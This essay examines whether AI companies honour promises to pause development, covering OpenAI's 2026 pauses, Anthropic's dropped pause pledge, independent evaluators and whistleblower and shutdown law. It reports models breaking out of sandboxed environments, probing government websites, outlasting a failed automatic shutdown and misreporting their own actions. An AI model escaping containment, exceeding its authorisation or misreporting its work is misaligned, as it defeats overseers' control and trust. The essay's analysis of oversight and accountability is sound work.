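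The person who proposed it could not lead the project and wanted first to survey researchers about which version, if any, they would sign. Any check of a work email address risked alerting the employer. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences.

The proposal presents a signature as stronger evidence than an open letter because it expresses readiness to make a sacrifice. That is true if the signatory thinks the threshold is within reach. Someone who expects it never to be met risks little except having their name leaked. If people kept this pledge about as often as they carry out everyday intentions, about 50 of a company's 100 signatories would follow through on the day. The organisers could set a higher threshold to allow for that, but fewer companies would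 then reach it.

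## What AI companies did when their promises to stop were tested

Nobody has yet tested the researchers' pledge. The companies that employ them had also made promises, some of them years earlier, and several of those were tested in 2026.

### What the companies had promised

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI said that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

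The clause answers the argument from replacement, because a company that joins a careful front-runner does not leave its place to a reckless one. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and it has never announced that one is. OpenAI perhaps came closest to using the clause in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined, and the two companies have competed hard ever since.

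Anthropic's promise was more definite. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If its models became more dangerous faster than it could put those safeguards in place, Anthropic would pause training until it had caught up. The promise applied whatever competitors did, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

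At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. Most of the leading companies have therefore promised to halt under some conditions, but each sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

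### How the promises scored

The frameworks that followed were mostly vague about stopping. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's lowest at 8, and the median was 18. On having a policy to pause development, none scored above 50 per cent and eight scored 25 or less. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as a pause, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

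Several companies also measured their risks against their competitors'. If each company may do whatever adds little to the danger others have already created, all of them can lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

A benchmark taken from nuclear power is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent. They also scored documents, so a careless company would outscore a careful one if its policy were better written.

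Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

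A zero meant that the search had found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Few companies had promised to publish such evidence, and they have a fair reason to keep security details private. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can check more than how many promises the companies broke. None of the eight commitments was to stop anything. They were much easier to keep than a promise to halt, yet adequate public evidence was still missing for about half of what the companies had promised.

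### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic never announced a pause under its 2023 policy. In February 2026 it published a new version, which dropped the commitment to pause alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think it would help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic made the same argument in its new policy, adding that careful developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Its other stated reasons were that tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous, that governments had not followed with the industry-wide rules it had hoped for, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

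Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If every company adopted that rule, at most one would have to slow down at any time, and a company that was unsure whether it led could always assume it didn't and carry on.

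Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm, which is the self-torturer's problem. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as part of their case. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

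As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, no dangerous model forced the decision. Its leaders had changed their minds about what pausing alone would achieve, so they faced the problem in Kavka's toxin puzzle and could no longer sincerely say that they would stop. Announcing this was more honest than leaving the promise on the website and breaking it later.

That defence doesn't help anyone who had relied on the promise. Competitive pressure was already obvious in 2023, and a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did was valuable because it was supposed to withstand that pressure. Some employees may have joined because of it, and Hubinger had defended such policies in public. Anthropic lost some of its reputation by making the change, but it had not given up any work, because the policy had not yet required it to.

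### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI did stop some work. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had slowed down, but news reports differed on whether it had paused training, some aspects of training, or all development of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The main stoppage was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds what the company told reporters about the work that continued.

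| Work at OpenAI | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Stopped straight after the Hugging Face break-in, then resumed case by case under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
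| Many training and testing jobs for Astra, an unreleased model | Still on hold on 18 August, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued |
| Other research, and work on products for customers | Continued |

OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one stage of training on one group of models, so "OpenAI paused AI development for two weeks" is an overstatement. Some of the other stoppages lasted longer, which the shorter headlines left out. The Associated Press later dated this first halt to July, probably because OpenAI restricted some work as soon as it learned of the break-in and told the public about the rest in August.

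The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes the pause to the break-in and to OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath a more worrying reason, which Mowshowitz quotes: the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's leaders decided to pause without an order from a regulator or court, and Altman, Brockman and Pachocki all defended the decision in public.

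The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so that it could work out further protections. To that extent, setting a threshold in advance worked, because OpenAI stopped a good deal of work when it found that it might have crossed it. The same week, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Companies need to update such documents, but a company that rewrites its rules just after they have begun to constrain it should expect people to compare the two versions closely.

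The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and began releasing the model within days, as Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September. Less than five weeks had passed since the first suspicion that Astra was at that level. OpenAI may have had a well-prepared plan and carried it out quickly, or it may have set the standard for adequate safeguards at a level it could reach by September. Since OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided that Astra met it, outsiders mostly have to rely on its word.

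OpenAI said that the new security had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, but gave no total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion from April to June, or about $74 million a day, so even the higher figure is about five hours' revenue. The lost research time probably cost far more, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much.

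The pause is more impressive because investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth, as Liu (2026) reports in *Slamming on the Brakes*, published by the Chinese outlet Yicai. OpenAI's operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion in the quarter, and Anthropic had reported revenue of more than $11.5 billion. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Liu quotes some online commenters who wondered whether a company could use "paused for safety" to explain a training run that was simply going badly. That suspicion seems weak here because the break-in certainly happened, but a future pause without a public incident would be harder to tell from an excuse.

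Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safety had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had itself recently disclosed break-ins by Claude models, which made the timing of this statement awkward.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again within weeks. On 20 September an internal research model, working on a question in a supposedly offline environment, found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to consult an outside chatbot. This did little harm in itself, but what followed was more troubling, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody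 stopped it by hand.

In August OpenAI said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was a false alarm. A month later, after what seems to have been such an alert, stopping a run took about five times that long. This was a small-scale promise to stop, with a clear trigger, a deadline and no commercial reason to delay. The people involved noticed the problem and presumably wanted to stop the run, but they may have assumed that the system had already stopped it.

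On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. This seems to have been a broader pause than the one in August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again in future. The US government was not pressing for a pause, and President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

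OpenAI also abandoned the model that had got out. It planned a new training run with improvements to alignment rather than resuming the old one. This went further than a delay because the company discarded work it had already paid for, which people find hard to do. But OpenAI still meant to build a better-behaved model of the same kind, so that line of development continued.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the resumption on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access during training. If both dates are right, the public learned of the pause five days after it began and of its end three weeks after training resumed. A competitor that wanted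 to slow down for as long as OpenAI did would not have known during those three weeks that OpenAI was training again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, in the middle of the second pause, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done.

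These faults were closely tied to what made the model attractive. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. Jain said that it had become more persistent. Customers will pay for an assistant that keeps trying when its first approach fails, but one that also keeps trying after it runs into a restriction is the sort of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

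Reporters disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Ray's version fits later events better, since the next model to appear, in November, was GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference was small for customers, who waited about a month longer than planned for an improved Astra. Either way, OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1, and withholding a finished model does not prevent the dangers that arise inside the company, where most of the summer's incidents began.

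The decision not to release GPT-6.1 must have cost OpenAI some sales, though perhaps not many, because customers already had other new models to buy. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Releasing GPT-6.1 would also have been risky for the company. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington the day after the decision. OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain another incident caused by a model that had failed its own maker's tests. It might therefore have made the same choice even if it had only wanted to protect itself, rather than the public.

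Even so, the tests found a problem, and OpenAI put its safety team's judgement ahead of a planned launch and told the public why. By contrast, Morton Thiokol overruled its engineers in 1986. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objects that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The objection would be just as strong if OpenAI had got every such decision right, because nobody else could have overruled a decision to go ahead.

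### Has any company stopped for good?

OpenAI's conduct in August and September shows that an AI company will sometimes give up valuable work for safety while competitors carry on. It abandoned a training run and withheld a finished model, though no law required it to do either. Anthropic had also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. As early as February 2019, OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

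All of these were pauses, delays or withheld releases. A full halt, in which a company gives up a line of work because it is too dangerous, is much harder to find. The best candidates come from face recognition. In June 2020 IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. In 2021 Facebook switched off the system that recognised people in users' photos and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion of them. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire tools that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces, partly because experts doubted that this could be done reliably.

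Two of the three decisions were less final than they looked. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. IBM could say that the system was not "general-purpose". Facebook's parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again in 2024, to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' pictures. Microsoft's decision seems to have lasted better, though the company kept some of the technology for an app that helps blind people. None of these products was central to its company's business.

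Google made a broader promise in 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven. It published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025, and the blog post announcing its new principles referred to global competition for leadership in AI. That reason for ending the promise was close to the one Anthropic gave a year later.

No leading company is publicly known to have permanently given up, for safety reasons, a line of work it thought might lead to AGI. There may be unreported cases, since a company has little reason to announce that it has dropped a dangerous idea its competitors haven't had.

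The companies can also reasonably reply that nothing so far has called for a permanent halt. The break-ins did limited damage, engineers could close the security gaps, and a new training run might produce a better-behaved model. A railway that suspends its trains after a signal failure and restarts them once the signals work has behaved properly. If that is right, the companies haven't yet faced the hardest test, which is whether they would stop permanently if the harm called for it.

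But then their pauses say little about how they would do in it. Suppose that one company in ten would give up its main line of work if it proved too dangerous to continue. Suppose also that 90 per cent of such companies would have paused for two weeks in OpenAI's position, and so would 70 per cent of the others, who need to repair their security and their reputation in any case. All these figures are invented. Seeing a company pause then raises the chance that it would give up the work from 10 per cent to

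(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.72 ≈ 12.5 per cent.

The rise is small because a company that intends to carry on whatever happens has nearly as much reason to pause briefly.

Governments can force a stop that companies would not choose. The most sudden withdrawal of a leading model in 2026 happened on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected organisations. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known, and that no one had shown any harm. Global access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained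 a new filter. The order interrupted the use of two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop developing the next one.

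## What institutions add to conscience, and what they need from it

The Commerce Department's June order took effect whether or not Anthropic's leaders thought their models were dangerous. Most institutional mechanisms are less coercive. They make it easier for a willing developer to notice harm, act on her intention or halt the work, and some also make it harder for an unwilling developer to continue.

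### Three questions and a test for the answers

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people give up control of AI through successive delegations, until nobody is in a position to refuse. By control they mean that identifiable people can spot a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome, and that these people must answer for failing to do so. A chief executive who could stop a training run but never hears of the danger lacks control in this sense, as does a researcher who hears of it but can only write a memo.

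They put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI:

1. Which person on the inside has the power to refuse, and who takes responsibility for going ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

An answer must contain a name, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has used or tested one. For example, a hypothetical company might reply that Ana Ruiz has been able to stop any training run since 1 March, that staff brought her 40 objections, that she changed nine decisions and stopped two runs, and that outside observers watched a test of the shutdown in June. "We have robust internal processes" would meet none of the four requirements. Requiring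 a test is sensible because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it on 20 September.

This definition of control covers noticing, follow-through and power within one company, but Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that competitors could still undo the halt. They ask companies to publish their answers first. Any company could do this alone, because the answers would reveal who makes decisions, not how the models work. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop the work would come later and take effect only once enough companies had signed, and legislation would follow. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions. The group does not claim to have shown that its measures would work.

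### Thresholds and named owners

A developer who sets a limit for herself can quietly move it. If an outsider controls the limit and checks whether the company has reached it, she needs less resolve to stop. But somebody still has to define the trigger and measure it, and METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much judgement that can take. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main benchmark gave 1.9, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An official enforcing a limit of 2 could have defended either halting the work or letting it continue.

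Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't require an estimate of the danger. A company would publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were settled in advance. It would also say which checks it had to finish before the next major step. If a company builds a model every two months and a review takes two months, the reviewers keep up. If AI tools cut the building time to one month, the reviewers will check only six of the twelve models built over the next year. Everyone could see the backlog, but a company could shrink it by making the review easier, and a review that finishes on time can still be wrong.

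Naming the person responsible for a decision helps mainly with follow-through, because people restrain themselves less when they share responsibility, as Bandura's shock experiment found. Under the proposal, before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. This record needs more than a signature. Morton Thiokol's recommendation to launch Challenger was signed, but a full record would also have shown officials the engineers' objections.

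Too much personal exposure can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A research director might similarly choose the test that would be easiest to cite at an inquiry. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge the owner on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than on the outcome.

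### An outsider who can stop the work

Besides having access to a bank, supervisors have pay that the bank cannot cut off when it dislikes their conclusions. They can move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or withdraw a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar team inside each AI company, paid for from a pooled fund. The team could block three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

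Such a team would repair the third condition directly. A safety lead who could not persuade her superiors could go to someone who owned no shares in the company. But the company could negotiate triggers that nothing would ever meet. It could also leave the contract or move the work abroad when a stop threatened years of effort, which is when the contract would matter most.

A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. American aviation officials let Boeing check its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

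### What evaluators may see and say

AI companies have so far let in evaluators, who investigate and report, but not supervisors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff.

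OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

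| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
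| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Outside evaluators help mainly with noticing harm, since they have less to lose from bad news than the people who built the model. They may also help a halt last, because a competitor is more likely to believe an evaluator such as METR than a press release from Anthropic.

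*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. But those ties have not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the claim based on other evidence, but said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it and had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR could not make Anthropic act on this criticism.

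Even the power to publish is weaker when the developer can redact the report. For the November study of research speed, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason for anyone who hopes to slow the race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't check.

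OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they may see more. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Apollo could at least say so because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

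The rule about internal models may be the most serious restriction, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the dates support its argument. Under the current terms, Transluce could find a similar danger in an internal model and be unable to tell the public. It would give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would then decide whether to act. Writing in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop its work.

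### Protection for people who speak up

The person who notices a danger often can't halt the work, and she may lose her job for reporting it. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of leading AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. An employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. The largest developers must also offer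 an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

This protection probably would not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon, and it does not cover posts on X. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report a violation of the law, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking the law.

Federal law has a similar gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts protect people who report securities fraud. They might help an employee whose company lied to investors about a danger, but not one whose company described the danger honestly and continued the work. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed protecting people who report substantial dangers from AI even where nobody had broken a law.

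The European Union's rules cover more people, including contractors and former staff. Its whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower has to show that it had another reason, and whistleblowers may go to the press if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. The directive protects only people who report a breach, so it would do little for someone who thought a lawful project should stop.

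The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows why such cases are hard to judge. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say they were punished for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust". Both sides could be partly right, because a document that shows a danger may also be confidential. SB 53 would help the researchers only if they had reported a kind of danger the law covers to people it covers. They could then win unless OpenAI produced clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

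Their colleagues may draw conclusions about the dismissals long before a court does. The three say the dismissals will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI has publicly answered that claim, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

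Even a report that reaches the right official may not stop the work. California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53 but can't use the law to halt a training run. Perez finds the same pattern across American state AI laws, which require companies to assess, report or disclose but don't say who may interrupt a system.

### The power to withdraw a model

The June order quickly interrupted two systems. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Claude Fable 5 down. A legal power like this works even when a developer has not noticed the harm or doesn't want to stop. It can also help a halt last, since a government can give the same order to every company in its territory, though not to those abroad.

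But the government had improvised. Perez notes that it never published the order, stated its legal basis or disclosed a specific finding about national security. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that other public models had comparable abilities. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law. An executive order signed a week earlier expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of new models before release.

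The officials may have protected the public from a model that its maker was still willing to sell, or they may have needlessly taken a useful tool away from the cybersecurity defenders who had been using Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders can't tell which, because the evidence is secret. A government that can stop a model without giving reasons could also do so to punish a company it dislikes.

Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

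Legal authority would not be enough. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and they found that no stop occurred in about 80 per cent of them. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an agent but nobody did, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means, not of legal right. The percentages are rough because the classification depends on news reports and on the models' reading of them. Still, a court order is of little use against agents that can copy themselves to unmonitored machines.

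### The button at Davis station

Conscience is weak, but it still matters alongside rules, because the companies that the rules would govern have most of the knowledge needed to write them. Supervisors will also depend on these companies for access and often for staff. An official who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason to be lenient with it now.

Good rules also need somebody to apply them. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez describes how riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside them without permission, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived, and McCluskey died ten days later.

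Such indifference is unusual. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders may also have been confused rather than callous, in which case a drill would have helped more than a moral appeal. But the conditions for using the button were ideal. The danger was visible, the authority to press it was clear, and a rider would have lost nothing by pressing it. Someone who suspends a training run at an AI company has none of these advantages.

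The students in the Amsterdam experiment also had an easy, anonymous way to report the experimenter, and fewer than one in ten used it.

Conscience without institutional support does no better. Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb, and Boisjoly's objections did not delay the launch. Employees are also less likely to report wrongdoing when they think nobody will listen, so a company that ignores one objector may discourage others from speaking up.

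### Rivals or complements

Frances Kelsey had both a conscience and the power to act on it. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application was one of the first Kelsey handled at the Food and Drug Administration. The drug would go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor, so she returned the application as incomplete each time the company submitted it. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States.

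A reviewer who wanted to avoid conflict could have let the 60 days pass. But Kelsey's doubts would have achieved little if she had been an ordinary doctor writing to the manufacturer. The law also required the company to show that its drug was safe, so she did not have to prove it was dangerous, a burden that Boisjoly faced.

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose an employee has noticed a real danger. The table gives the chance that she gets the work stopped, depending on how likely she is to try and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The figures are invented.

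| | Without a supervisor, 10% of attempts succeed | With a supervisor, 60% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of employees try | 3% | 18% |
| 60% of employees try | 6% | 36% |

Doubling the share of employees who try adds three percentage points without a supervisor and eighteen with one. The supervisor also adds twice as many points at the company where more employees try.

An institution can also weaken conscience. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as something they could pay for, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Similarly, the AI builders in Hagtvedt and colleagues' interviews who left moral worries to regulators felt freer to get on with their work. Suppose hiring a supervisor makes employees leave the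 worrying to her, and the share who try to stop the work falls from 60 per cent to 30. The chance of a halt still rises from 6 per cent to 18. The share would have to fall below 10 per cent before the supervisor made a halt less likely.

Conscience and institutions are closer to being substitutes when a safeguard works without anyone's courage. If an automatic shutdown reliably caught half of all dangers, doubling the share of employees who try would add nine points at the supervised company instead of eighteen. The two can also compete in politics. Gyges suspects that companies are offering friendly evaluators to avoid a regulator with real powers. That motive is hard to establish, but even without it, a legislature could mistakenly treat evaluators who can only publish as though they could also stop the work.

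Good rules can reduce the courage it takes to halt something. After thalidomide, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold, so a reviewer with doubts can keep a drug off the market by declining to sign. American AI companies need no such approval to release a model, so an official with doubts has to find the legal authority to block the release and then be willing to use it.
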